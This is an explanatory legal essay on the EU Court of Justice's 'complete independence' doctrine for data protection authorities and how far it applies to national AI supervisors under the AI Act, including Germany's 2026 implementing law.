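# The EU Court's "complete independence" doctrine and who should supervise AI

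## What the Court of Justice decided about data protection authorities

European Union law requires "complete independence" of data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce data protection law in a member state or region. They must make decisions without instructions or any direct or indirect outside influence, including from their own government. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave the phrase this meaning on 9 March 2010 in *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (2010), case C-518/07. The judgment did not concern artificial intelligence, but it bears on a dispute about supervision under the EU's AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, national market surveillance authorities check AI systems on the market and in use, and can order corrections and penalties. The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models (models that can serve many tasks,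 such as those behind chatbots) and on some AI systems. The Act requires the national authorities to act independently but does not call for "complete" independence, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. People disagree about how independent of government each must be, and those who want more independence cite the 2010 judgment.

### The German system and two readings of one phrase

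The phrase "with complete independence" came from the Data Protection Directive of 1995 (Directive 95/46), the forerunner of today's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 28(1) required every member state to set up one or more supervisory authorities that would act this way, but the directive did not define the phrase. The authorities could demand access to data, order a company to block or destroy it, ban processing temporarily or permanently, and go to court.

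Germany had two systems for supervising data processing. Federal and regional commissioners supervised public bodies. They answered only to their parliaments, and the bodies they supervised could not normally instruct them. Each Land (one of Germany's federal states) organised its own supervision of private companies and of publicly owned undertakings that compete on the market. Every Land's law placed the authority responsible under State scrutiny, which meant the government could review, cancel or replace its decisions. The Commission objected only to this second system. It wrote to Germany in July 2005 and sued in November 2007, with the support of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data.

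All sides agreed that companies must not influence the authorities that supervise them, but they disagreed over whether government scrutiny counts as outside influence. Germany argued for functional independence, meaning that an authority must be independent of those companies and free of external pressure. It said a ministry's review is not external because the ministry and the authority belong to the same administration and both have to carry out the directive, so the administration is checking itself. The Commission and the EDPS read "complete independence" broadly, as freedom from any influence, whether from another authority or from outside the administration.

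### From the wording to the definition

The CJEU began with the wording of the directive. Because the directive did not define "complete independence", the judges used the phrase's ordinary meaning, and paragraph 18 describes an independent public body as one that can act completely freely, without instructions or pressure. The Court found nothing in the text that limited this independence to relations with the supervised companies. Instead, in paragraph 19, it took the word "complete" to imply a power of decision free of "any direct or indirect external influence".

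The Court then considered the directive's purpose. The directive aimed to ensure both the free movement of personal data within the internal market and a high level of protection for fundamental rights, above all the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. These aims can conflict, and a supervisory authority has to strike a fair balance between them. In paragraph 23, the Court called the authorities "guardians" of the rights at stake. It explained in paragraph 25 that their independence is meant to make supervision effective and reliable for the people and bodies affected by their decisions, not to give officials a special status. The Court therefore concluded that an authority must act objectively and impartially, and that to do so it must be free from influence by the State as well as by companies.

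The Court's third argument compared the directive with the regulation that created the EDPS. That regulation also referred to complete independence, and it barred the EDPS from seeking or taking instructions from anybody. Because both texts rested on the same general concept, the Court read them alike in paragraph 28 and applied the ban on instructions to national authorities. This is the weakest of the three arguments. The regulation dates from 2000, five years after the directive, so one could equally infer that the legislature added a ban it had left out in 1995. The Court did not test that possibility. In paragraph 29 it declined to examine the directive's origins, on which the Commission and Germany had given contradictory accounts.

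In paragraph 30, the Court defines independence as freedom from influence by the supervised bodies and from any directions or other external influence, direct or indirect, that could call the authority's balancing task into question.

### Why the mere risk of influence was enough

State scrutiny was incompatible with that definition, although the CJEU did not find that any Land had misused it. The Court accepted, in paragraph 33, that Germany wanted scrutiny only to make sure that the authorities kept to the law. It objected because the officials who carried out the scrutiny were part of the general administration and under the control of the Land government, which may have its own reasons to be lenient with a company that breaks data protection rules.

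Paragraph 35 gives those reasons, which the EDPS had supplied. A government may take part in the processing, for instance through a public-private partnership or a contract with a private firm. It may want access to a company's database for taxation or law enforcement. It may also be inclined to favour firms that matter to the regional economy. A government can have these interests without acting in bad faith, and they all concern private companies, where Germany had thought government oversight harmless.

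The Court then held, in paragraph 36, that the "mere risk" of political influence was enough to hinder an authority's independent work. First, it accepted the Commission's point about prior compliance, meaning that an authority that knows how the body above it tends to decide may adapt its own decisions in advance. Second, guardians of the right to private life must be "above any suspicion of partiality", which an authority cannot be if a ministry can replace its decisions.

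In November 2009, Advocate General Ján Mazák, who advised the judges in a reasoned but non-binding opinion, had recommended the opposite result, proposing to dismiss the case. According to the blogger martinned's summary in *This Week in Luxembourg* (2009), Mazák accepted some State supervision as long as it did not jeopardise the authority's ability to work independently, and thought the Commission had not shown that it did. Boris (2010), in *A judgment handed down by the Grand Chamber of the European Court*, considered the evidence against Germany fragile for the same reason. She quoted Mazák's reminder that the Commission must prove an infringement "without being able to rely on any presumption", and noted that it had brought no evidence of harm.

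Mazák and the judges disagreed about what the Commission had to prove. The Commission needed examples of interference, and had none, if independence describes how an authority behaves, but the Länder's own statutes were sufficient proof if it describes the authority's legal position. Prior compliance gives the Court's view some force. If an authority avoids every decision that the ministry might overturn, the ministry never has to intervene, and the file shows no interference. This also makes the argument hard to refute, because a government that has never interfered cannot use its record to show that the authority isn't complying in advance.

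### Democracy and the power to correct a regulator

Germany's strongest defence was constitutional. It argued that in a democracy, the administration follows the instructions of a government that answers to parliament. Data protection authorities can intervene in the rights of citizens and companies, so a minister has to be able to check what they do. Without that oversight, Germany argued, voters would lose their control over the authorities.

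The CJEU accepted in paragraph 41 that the principle of democracy is part of EU law and had to be considered when interpreting the directive. But it held that the principle does not forbid public authorities outside the ordinary hierarchy. Member states, including Germany, have many such authorities, often for regulatory work or tasks that must stay free of political influence, and they remain bound by the law and subject to court review. The Court called the absence of any parliamentary influence "inconceivable" and listed the forms it may take in paragraphs 44 and 45. Parliament or the government may appoint an authority's heads, and the legislature may define the authority's powers and require it to report to parliament.

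The Court rejected two further defences more briefly. Germany argued that the EU's competence to build the internal market did not extend to the internal organisation of Germany's administration. The Court replied that equal protection in every member state helps data move freely, and that equal protection requires independent supervision. Germany also argued that EU law should respect well-established national arrangements, and that its own system had worked for almost thirty years and served as a model abroad. The Court answered in paragraph 55 that ruling out State scrutiny did not go beyond what the aims of the Treaty required.

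Within a week, the British technology-law society SCL published a sceptical comment, *The Independence Illusion* (2010). It argued that independence is always relative, even for judges, since people would expect someone, probably from the State, to step in if a judge slept through the closing arguments. The Commission had described German scrutiny as a way to establish whether the authorities' monitoring was rational, lawful and proportionate, and SCL thought this check necessary in a democratic society. In SCL's view, the ruling produced the absence of parliamentary influence that the Court itself had called inconceivable.

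That last charge goes too far, given the appointments, statutory limits and reports that the judgment leaves to parliament and government, but the underlying worry is sounder. A court can annul an unlawful decision, but only after someone brings a case, and it does not replace a lawful decision merely because a different one would have been wiser. Parliament can change the statute or decline to reappoint the authority's head, but these are slow and imprecise ways to deal with a single bad decision. A minister with a power of scrutiny could correct the decision at once. The Court ruled out this kind of correction because the same power would let a minister replace a good decision with a bad one.

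### Austria and Hungary: indirect influence

In April 2011 the Commission still had to send Germany a formal letter asking it to comply with the judgment, according to Dissent (2011), in *European Commission requests Germany to ensure independence of data supervisory authority*. Boris observed that the Court had not specified what complete independence consists of, whether institutional, organisational or budgetary. Two later cases partly clarified this.

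In *Commission v Austria* (2012), case C-614/10, the Court found the set-up of Austria's authority, the Datenschutzkommission (DSK), unlawful in three respects. The "managing member" who ran the DSK's daily business was a federal official supervised by a superior in the civil service. The DSK's office consisted of staff from the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department. And the Chancellor had a right to information about all aspects of the DSK's work at any time. The Court ruled this way even though Austrian law forbade anyone to instruct the DSK's six members, which made it look better protected than its German counterparts.

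The CJEU held in paragraph 42 that freedom from instructions is essential to independence but not sufficient. (The judges called this freedom "functional independence", although the Austrian rule went further than what Germany had meant by that term in 2010, because it also barred instructions from the government.) A superior who influences an official's promotion does not need to give orders, because the official may comply in advance in the hope of a good evaluation. The staffing also raised a problem of appearances, because the DSK supervised the Chancellery, yet Chancellery officials prepared its work and its part-time members relied heavily on them. Austria replied that the DSK itself had chosen, in its internal rules, to make the federal official its managing member. The Court rejected this argument because the State must guarantee independence by law, whatever the authority chooses.

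The ruling also limited what independence requires. An authority does not need its own budget, and it may come under a ministry for budgetary purposes (paragraph 58), provided that the way it gets staff and equipment does not prevent it from acting independently. The Court rejected the Chancellor's right to information because it was unconditional and covered everything, which suggests that the Court might accept a narrower right. Mazák was again the Advocate General, and this time he sided with the Commission, according to the civil liberties group Statewatch.

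The Austrian judgment also changed the doctrine's legal basis. In 2010 the Court had relied on the directive, the European Convention on Human Rights and general principles of EU law, without citing the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In paragraph 36 of the Austrian judgment, it traced the requirement of control by an independent authority to primary law, the treaty-level rules that ordinary EU legislation cannot override. It cited the data protection provisions in Article 8(3) of the Charter and Article 16(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The word "complete" still came from the directive, so a future EU legislature could rephrase the standard, but it could not abolish independent supervision of data protection without a treaty change.

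Balthasar (2013), in *'Complete Independence' of National Data Protection Supervisory Authorities*, criticised the 2010 judgment and welcomed the Austrian one as far more moderate. That is fair on budgets, but on staff and careers the Court required more than it had in 2010, when nobody had raised those points. Balthasar still objected that the standard seemed to exceed what suffices for judges, which is odd when judges review the authorities' decisions. Austria and Germany had made a similar comparison in the case itself, arguing that the DSK was independent enough to count as a court, and the Court had answered that "complete independence" in the directive has a meaning of its own. Balthasar's other objection, which matters more outside data protection, was that the arguments for complete independence have no intrinsic link with personal data and would fit all kinds of regulators. This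 is plainly true of the arguments about prior compliance and suspicion of partiality, but not of the one based on Article 8(3) of the Charter, which covers only data protection.

The Hungarian case concerned Hungary's dismissal of its data protection supervisor, Mr Jóri, through a reform. He began a six-year term in September 2008. A new constitution came into force on 1 January 2012, and its transitional rules ended his term the day before. A new authority took over his work under a head whom the prime minister had proposed. Hungary argued that the directive protects an authority's work but gives no individual a right to lead it, so replacing the head made little difference as long as the new authority could operate freely.

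In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), case C-288/12, the Court ruled that Hungary had breached the requirement of complete independence by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. If a state could cut a term short contrary to its own rules, the supervisor would be under threat of dismissal from the first day and could begin complying with the government's wishes in advance. Complete independence therefore includes the right to serve the full term, unless the safeguards in existing law allow an earlier end. Member states may change the institutional model, but they must let the incumbent finish the term (paragraph 60). The Court did not accept the constitutional rank of the dismissal as an excuse. As in the Austrian case, it based the independence requirement on the directive, together with Article 8(3) of the Charter and Article 16(2) of the Treaty.

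Hungary replied that if fear of losing office compromises a supervisor, so does the hope of a second term or another public post, and the Commission's logic would therefore forbid reappointment too. The CJEU did not address this argument in its findings. The rules for the EDPS, which the Court used as a comparison, allowed reappointment, so the doctrine evidently tolerates some incentives to please those in power.

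### Article 52 of the GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, turned most of this case law into legislation. Article 52(1), quoted in a report on data protection authorities by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2024), keeps the standard of complete independence and applies it to both an authority's tasks and its powers. Article 52(2) adds that an authority's members must be free from direct or indirect external influence and must not seek or take instructions. A GDPR guide by the law firm Bird & Bird describes the accompanying rules as a more detailed version of the old Article 28. Each authority chooses and directs its own staff, which resolves the problem in the Austrian case. Its members serve for at least four years. It also has a separate public budget, which may form part of the national budget. This goes further than the Court, which did not require a separate budget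 in 2012. Article 52 is part of a regulation, but its core requirement of independence is also supported by the Charter and the Treaty.

### Energy regulators: the doctrine outside data protection

In 2021 the Court ruled on how independent an energy regulator must be, in another case against Germany. The regulator was the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency for energy, telecoms and other networks, which has also had a central role in AI supervision since July 2026. German law allowed the federal government to set, by regulation, the methods for calculating what companies pay to use electricity and gas networks. Two EU directives of 2009 reserved that task for the national regulator. They also barred its staff from taking direct instructions from any government and required member states to ensure that it could decide "independently from any political body".

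In *Commission v Germany* (case C-718/18), Advocate General Pitruzzella (2021) used the 2010 judgment to support a broad reading of energy regulators' independence. He wrote that the Court had interpreted the independence of such authorities as broadly as possible even outside energy. He also found a conflict of interest like the one in paragraph 35 of that judgment, because in many countries the dominant energy company is a former State monopoly in which the government still holds shares. His main grounds, however, were the text, aims and structure of the energy directives.

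On 2 September 2021 the Court upheld all the Commission's complaints. According to the law firm White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*, the judges required, at paragraphs 112 and 130, independence from the national parliament as well as from the government. This went further than the Court's 2010 ruling, which had named the legislature's power to define an authority's tasks as a safeguard for democracy. Even an act of parliament could no longer prescribe how the German regulator should calculate network charges.

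The judges answered the democracy objection partly by repeating that parliament or government may appoint the regulator's heads and that parliament may scrutinise its work. They added that EU legislation, itself adopted democratically, already set the criteria for network charges in such detail that national criteria were unnecessary. Pitruzzella had made this argument more fully. He reasoned that the regulator's decisions are technical and leave no room for energy policy. For the same reason, he said, they satisfy the Meroni doctrine, the Court's limits on handing discretionary powers from the Commission to a separate agency, even if that doctrine applied to national bodies. This defence is much weaker where EU law leaves a regulator wide choices.

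The legal basis was narrower than in the data protection cases. The regulator's independence followed from the wording and purpose of the two energy directives. The paragraphs that refer to the Charter, as listed in the Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) summary *CJEU Case C-718/18 / Judgment*, deal with occupation, business, property and judicial protection, and none mentions Article 8(3). The Court is thus willing to demand very strong independence in a field that the Charter does not single out, when legislation requires it.

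The ruling drew criticism in Germany. White & Case called an authority independent of the legislature practically incompatible with the German understanding of the rule of law. It also warned of a gap in legal protection, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice already gives the regulator broad discretion and reviews it only lightly. The law firm Becker Büttner Held feared a "super-agency" that would make its own law and then apply it, Clean Energy Wire reported. That firm advises companies regulated by the Bundesnetzagentur, some of which were then fighting the agency over lower network fees. The objection about light judicial review matters regardless of the critics' clients, because in 2010 the Court had named review by the courts as one reason a regulator can safely do without a minister above it.

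## The case for fully independent national AI authorities

In the energy case the Court demanded strong independence because two directives required it, so the case for equally independent AI supervisors has to start from the AI Act. In June 2024, weeks before the Act entered into force, 34 civil society groups signed a letter calling for independent market surveillance authorities. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) led the effort, and its *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024) was the version for member states. One signatory, the Center for AI and Digital Policy Europe, explained the reasoning in its *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*. The group regards complete independence as a legal obligation that the Act imposes and the CJEU has clarified. It considers operational independence insufficient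 and wants "true independence from both State and market actors" so that the authorities can protect fundamental rights. It also expects independent authorities to find and correct biased systems, and to give the public a reason to trust systems that pass their checks.

The practical argument extends the Court's own reasoning to AI. An AI authority will sometimes have to order a ministry to stop using a system, or order a company to withdraw one even though the government wants to attract that company. An authority under a minister might never issue such an order, out of what the Court calls "prior compliance" with the minister's wishes. Outsiders are unlikely to notice the omission, because a job applicant or a suspect seldom learns that an AI system misjudged them and so has no reason to complain.

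### What the Act requires

The Act's general standard applies to every national authority that enforces the Act. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 70*, these authorities "shall exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias", so that their work stays objective. Their members must avoid any action incompatible with their duties, and the state must give them enough money, equipment and expert staff. But the article does not ban ministerial instructions, set a minimum term of office or protect members against dismissal. The European Commission's *Recital 153*, part of the preamble, allows member states to appoint "any kind of public entity".

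The Act sets a stricter standard for some high-risk AI systems, its term for systems in uses it lists as dangerous to safety or rights. Article 74(8), in the European Commission's *Article 74*, covers biometric systems used for law enforcement, border management, justice and democracy, as well as the other listed high-risk systems in policing, migration, the courts and elections. To supervise these systems, a member state must appoint either a data protection authority or another body "designated pursuant to the same conditions" set out in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's 2016 law on data protection in policing.

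Those four articles contain most of what the Court had required in the German, Austrian and Hungarian cases. Article 41 requires independent public authorities. Article 42 requires "complete independence", forbids members to seek or take instructions, and gives each authority its own staff and a separate public budget. Under Article 43, a state can dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. Article 44 sets a minimum term of four years. Complete independence is therefore binding law for the uses in Article 74(8), without any need for an analogy with the 2010 judgment.

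Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) recount in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems* that the Commission's 2021 draft would have let member states give the task to other bodies that already supervised police and border authorities. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, objected to the limited role this left for data protection authorities in biometrics. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both removed the option.

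Outside those uses, the dispute is about the word "independently" in Article 70(1). Supporters of a broad reading can cite paragraph 18 of the 2010 judgment, where the Court reasoned that independence ordinarily means freedom from instructions and pressure, before it turned to the word "complete". That is a good textual argument, but Article 74(8) counts against it. If Article 70(1) already required complete independence of every authority, the legislature would hardly have needed to impose the policing directive's conditions on a short list of uses. The more natural reading is that Article 70(1) forbids a minister to make an authority favour a particular company, but not to hold a power to instruct the authority. This is close to what Advocate General Mazák proposed in 2009, and it has the same drawback, since someone would have to show that the minister had interfered.

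The AI Act uses the words "complete independence" only in its preamble. The passage, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 159*, states that the authorities should have such independence when they use their powers. A recital gives the legislature's reasons for the articles that follow. The CJEU held in *Nilsson* (1998), case C-162/97, that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the actual provisions. Judges may use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but not to impose a duty that the articles do not contain.

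Recital 159 would not help much with other AI systems even if it were binding. The sentence comes directly after one about biometric systems in policing, migration, justice and democratic processes, and most naturally refers to the authorities for those systems. Recital 156, on market surveillance authorities in general, repeats the weaker wording of Article 70(1). CAIDP Europe is therefore right about the uses in Article 74(8), but the text does not support extending the same obligation to every AI authority. The Court's "clarification" dealt with data protection. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found that no national court had yet referred a question to the CJEU about the EU's general market surveillance regulation, on which the AI Act builds.

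### Face recognition for a regional police force

Two examples show how far the Court's reasons for distrusting government oversight apply to AI. They come from areas where high-risk AI is common, at least in the EU's own administration. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (2026), Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the current EDPS, told members of the European Parliament about a survey of potentially high-risk systems in the EU institutions. He said the largest concentrations were in freedom, security and justice, and in employment.

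Suppose a regional police force buys a system from a local firm to compare faces in recorded footage with a database of suspects. The market surveillance authority can inspect the firm's documentation and its training and testing data, and can request the source code if these are not enough. The authority finds that the system wrongly matches people with dark skin more often than others, and considers ordering the firm to correct the fault or take the system off the market.

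The Court worried in 2010 that a government might take part in the data processing being supervised, for instance through a contract with a private firm. In this example the government is the customer. Its police chose the system, and its interior minister would have to defend the purchase. Germany recognised this problem even in its old arrangements, under which the commissioners who supervised public bodies answered only to parliament.

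The Court also noted that a government may want access to a company's database for law enforcement. Here, law enforcement is the system's only purpose. A minister under pressure to solve crimes may tolerate a rate of false matches that someone arrested because of one would find too high.

The Court's remaining concern was favouritism towards firms that matter to the regional economy. This concern applies fully if the regional government controls the authority, because a firm could lose customers elsewhere after a finding against it. The concern is weaker if the authority is national. A national ministry has less reason to protect one region's supplier, although it may still want a domestic AI industry to succeed.

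All three reasons also apply here, and the first two are stronger than they were in 2010, when the dispute concerned companies rather than the State's own police. The legislature reached the same result in a different way, through Article 74(8), which covers this system.

### A private hiring tool

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applications. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that employment is also among the high-risk fields in Annex III of the Act. But Article 74(8) does not mention employment, so the authority only has to meet the general standard in Article 70(1).

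The government plays no part in the supermarket chain's recruitment, but if ministries buy the same software for their own hiring, a finding against it would embarrass them too. Tax officials or the police are unlikely to want the applicants' files, and the data protection authority already supervises the handling of those files with complete independence under the GDPR. Economic favouritism is still a risk, because the chain may be one of the region's largest employers and the government may hope that the software company will grow.

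The concern about prior compliance also applies to AI supervision, since it arises wherever a superior can overturn decisions or influence careers. It would apply equally to an inspector of toys or lifts, which was Balthasar's objection to the doctrine. Supporters of complete independence can reply that a biased hiring tool threatens a fundamental right, while a faulty lift usually does not. That is a good reason for strong supervision, but the Charter's ban on discrimination in Article 21 does not require an independent authority, unlike Article 8(3) on personal data. Complete independence for supervisors of hiring tools is a reasonable proposal for legislation, but neither the Act nor the 2010 judgment requires it.

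### Independence does not settle which body to choose

Those who argue that AI authorities must be independent often conclude that member states should choose their data protection authorities for the role. The EDPB recommended this in its Statement 3/2024 of July 2024. According to Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, it wanted these authorities to be the market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI and each country's single point of contact, which deals with the public and with other countries. The EDPB cited their independence, their experience with related questions and their legal and technical skills, and thought their place in digital regulation would make cooperation easier. The French and Polish data protection authorities adopted this position.

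Independence is the weakest of these reasons for preferring one body over another, because Parliament can give any regulator fixed terms and freedom from instructions. Article 74(8) expressly allows for this even in policing. Expertise is a more specific reason, since data protection authorities have dealt with AI systems under the GDPR for years, whereas Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite a concern that product-safety authorities might take an oversimplified view of how AI works. Data protection authorities also have a practical advantage in supervising police systems, because Recital 159 preserves their access to sensitive operational data under the Law Enforcement Directive, even where the AI Act restricts what a market surveillance authority may see.

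In his address to Parliament in March 2026, Wiewiórowski was more cautious than the EDPB had been in its recommendation, and did not demand complete independence for all AI authorities. The Act makes the EDPS the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions, which many early commentators had taken as a hint to member states. Wiewiórowski acknowledged that the Act left the choice to member states and that they had chosen differently, mainly because of the scope of "the market". He stressed that data protection authorities keep all their powers over personal data in AI systems, even if they have no role under the Act.

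CAIDP Europe accepts the first claim but doubts the second. It warns that making data protection authorities responsible for AI could have a "negative spill-over effect on their independence". Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou similarly question whether data protection authorities acting only as market surveillance authorities might lack the independence that the Charter requires for data protection supervision. For example, if the same officials supervised hiring tools under both AI and data protection law, and a ministry could instruct them only on AI, its pressure could still affect their data protection decisions. The EDPS has put its AI Act work in a unit organisationally separate from its data protection staff. This protects each role from the other, but a national authority would also need protection from the ministry.

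Capacity is a separate problem. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou note that data protection authorities already struggle to keep up with their work and have so far done little to enforce the Law Enforcement Directive. Their legal independence has not prevented this, and they would need more staff and money to supervise AI as well.

### What member states have done so far

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Pinto found that on 23 July, 13 of the 27 had not publicly announced their choices and 21 had not submitted an implementing law to parliament. Only Denmark and Lithuania completed the legal designation on time, so the other 25 were late. That count is strict, since it includes Cyprus, which had announced its authorities and notified the Commission but had not published a law. Denmark was only partly on time. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk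 klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that it still had no supervisor for the Act's transparency rules on chatbots and deepfakes when they took effect in August 2026. The government's bill had lapsed because of the March election.

Progress after the deadline was slow. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) noted that the Commission's list of single points of contact had eight entries in March 2026, and the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI systems. Another 12 had pending proposals, had made announcements or had appointed one of the two, and six had appointed neither.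 Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) found a national AI law in force in only four of the 21 member states it surveyed that month. Germany designated the Bundesnetzagentur in July. Cabas Arráiz's later mapping, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (2026), lists 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries. It classes Austria and Belgium as having a central AI authority, although the institute's June count had found no authority appointed in either country.

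Pinto provides the clearest count, covering the 14 states whose plans were public in July 2025. Nine gave their data protection authority a market surveillance role, and one made it the single point of contact. The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland left theirs out, and the German data protection authorities protested. Many of these plans were still drafts, and the Bulgarian and German ones had no official endorsement. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's table listed data protection authorities among the designated supervisors in Denmark and Malta, and among the proposed ones in Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovakia. The true number is probably higher, because the table does not list every authority in countries that divide the work among many. Governments have partly followed the EDPB's advice, usually giving data protection authorities a share of the work but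 seldom the leading role.

Leaving out the data protection authority does not in itself breach the Act if another body with the same guarantees covers the uses in Article 74(8). Hungary's choice is harder to defend because a government decree made the Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority. A serving minister cannot meet the conditions of the Law Enforcement Directive, so Hungary needs a different authority for police, migration, justice and election systems. Even for hiring tools, it is doubtful that a minister responsible for helping companies grow can supervise them "impartially and without bias". The Commission can open infringement proceedings against states that fail to designate an authority, and CAIDP Europe expects disputes over independence to reach the CJEU.

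Neither the police system nor the hiring tool would face the high-risk rules yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards were missing and national supervision was not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the duties for the uses in Annex III, including both examples, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Nobody can therefore compare yet how independent and government-controlled authorities enforce these rules. The Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but the EDPS's early experience with them provides little evidence. It asked the EU institutions to check their own systems for prohibited practices, and they reported none.

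## The case for AI supervision within the administration, and Germany's compromise

The AI Act can also be read as product safety law, which ordinary administrations enforce for toys, lifts and medical devices. Hardly anyone demands that those inspectors be independent of their minister. The German federal government took this view in March 2026, when it sent parliament its implementing bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundestag, 2026). It called the Act product regulation at its core because the Act relies on familiar tools: pre-sale checks, approved bodies that carry out some of them, and authorities that inspect products already on the market.

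The wording of Article 70(1) supports this reading. Its general standard, "independently, impartially and without bias", also binds product inspectors under Article 11(2) of the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019. If that standard ruled out ministerial instructions, every EU ministry that controls a toy inspectorate would have had to give up that control years ago.

Article 50 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires each country's coordinator to act with "complete independence" and bars it from seeking or taking instructions from any other public authority or private party. Two years later, the EU legislature left both the word "complete" and the ban on instructions out of Article 70(1) of the AI Act. The omission does not show that the legislature wanted ministers to give instructions, but it makes it hard to argue that the legislature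 forbade them to.

The product safety argument works best for AI built into physical products. The Bundesrat, which represents the Länder governments in federal legislation, wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise such systems too. The government refused in its reply, printed in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026). It argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine, toy or medical device that contains it, so one authority should assess both. Manufacturers would also keep the inspectors they already know.

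The argument is weaker for software that ranks job applicants or assesses asylum claims. The government acknowledged in the bill that the Act extends market surveillance to fields such as employment, policing and migration, where no existing supervision was available to build on. Buyers have a reason to complain about a faulty machine because it usually injures the people who use it, but an employer may be satisfied with a biased hiring tool that harms applicants who never chose it.

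### Answerable ministers and consistent rulings

Supervision within the administration also makes a minister politically responsible. Suppose an authority ignores complaints about a hiring tool for a year. If the authority works under a minister, members of parliament can question the minister, who can order it to investigate. If it is completely independent, the minister can only reply that the law forbids interference.

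In 2010 the CJEU held that democracy allows authorities outside the ministerial hierarchy. It did not hold that EU law requires them in every field, so this argument can still be made where the EU legislature has not demanded complete independence. In those fields, a member state may decide that a minister's power to correct mistakes is worth the risk of political pressure.

The Austrian government stressed independence from the companies concerned when it answered a parliamentary question on AI supervision in 2026. This is close to functional independence, the reading Germany argued for in the case it lost in 2010. Germany lost because the data protection directive required "complete" independence. Article 70(1) does not use that word, so the Austrian position is defensible for hiring tools and most other AI systems. It is not enough for the policing, migration, justice and election systems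 in Article 74(8), whose supervisors must also be free of instructions from the government. It also does not answer the Court's point about prior compliance, since an official who is independent of every company can still avoid decisions that would annoy the minister.

The German government gave the Bundestag three reasons for not handing supervision of the sensitive uses to an existing body such as the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection. It said that companies and public bodies might not know which authority was responsible for them. It also argued that two authorities might interpret the Act differently, especially as data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation. Its third reason was that AI specialists are scarce, so the authorities would compete for the same people.

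These are good reasons to have few supervisors, but they do not settle how independent the supervisors should be. A single regulator can be completely independent, and authorities that answer to different ministries can contradict one another. The government's claim about expertise also counts against product inspectors, who know how to test whether a system meets a technical standard but have little experience of judging whether a police force's use of it is fair.

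### How Germany divided the work

Germany's implementing act, the KI-MIG (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), combines both approaches. It is dated 22 July and appeared in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, on 28 July. Under § 2(1), the Bundesnetzagentur is the market surveillance authority unless the act names another body. The agency is also the single point of contact, receives complaints, coordinates the other authorities and runs at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision.

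The government's influence varies with the system and its user:

| AI system | Supervisor | Influence of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools and most other high-risk uses | Bundesnetzagentur | The digital ministry can review decisions |
| AI in machines, toys or medical devices | The existing product safety authorities | As under existing product law |
| Policing, migration, justice and election systems | A chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur | The act forbids instructions |
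| Systems used by Länder public bodies | Authorities chosen by each Land | Must meet Article 74(8) for the sensitive uses |
| Systems used by federal tax authorities to administer taxes | Bundesnetzagentur, or the finance ministry if they disagree | The finance ministry must consent to enforcement |

The first row follows from the bill's budget section, which mentions an area of the agency under the digital ministry's *Fachaufsicht* and provides for additional posts there. *Fachaufsicht* means that a ministry checks whether decisions are sensible as well as lawful. The CJEU ruled out this kind of State scrutiny for data protection authorities in 2010. It is probably lawful for hiring tools, because only the general standard in Article 70(1) applies.

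The rule for tax authorities is harder to defend. The Bundesnetzagentur may investigate a tax authority it suspects of breaking the Act, but § 2(7) allows it to use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's consent. It can set the ministry a deadline, and if the two have not agreed by then, the ministry takes over the case. The government explained that Germany's constitution protects the federal tax administration's control over its own affairs, and that the ministry would have to act independently and impartially.

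But the finance ministry is the tax authorities' own superior, so letting it decide whether to act against them falls short even of functional independence, which requires the supervisor to be separate from the supervised. During the bill's passage, parliament extended the rule to the pension institution for public employees.

The Länder have their own supervisors because, in the federal government's view, the constitution does not let a federal authority supervise them. This matters for policing because most German police officers work for a Land. If a Land police force uses the face recognition system from the earlier example, an authority chosen by that Land, not the federal chamber, will supervise its use. The Land government buys the system, runs the police and decides who supervises them, which is the combination of interests that worried the Court in 2010. The federal government reminded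 the Länder in the bill that Article 74(8) binds them too, but the KI-MIG does not set out how they must comply.

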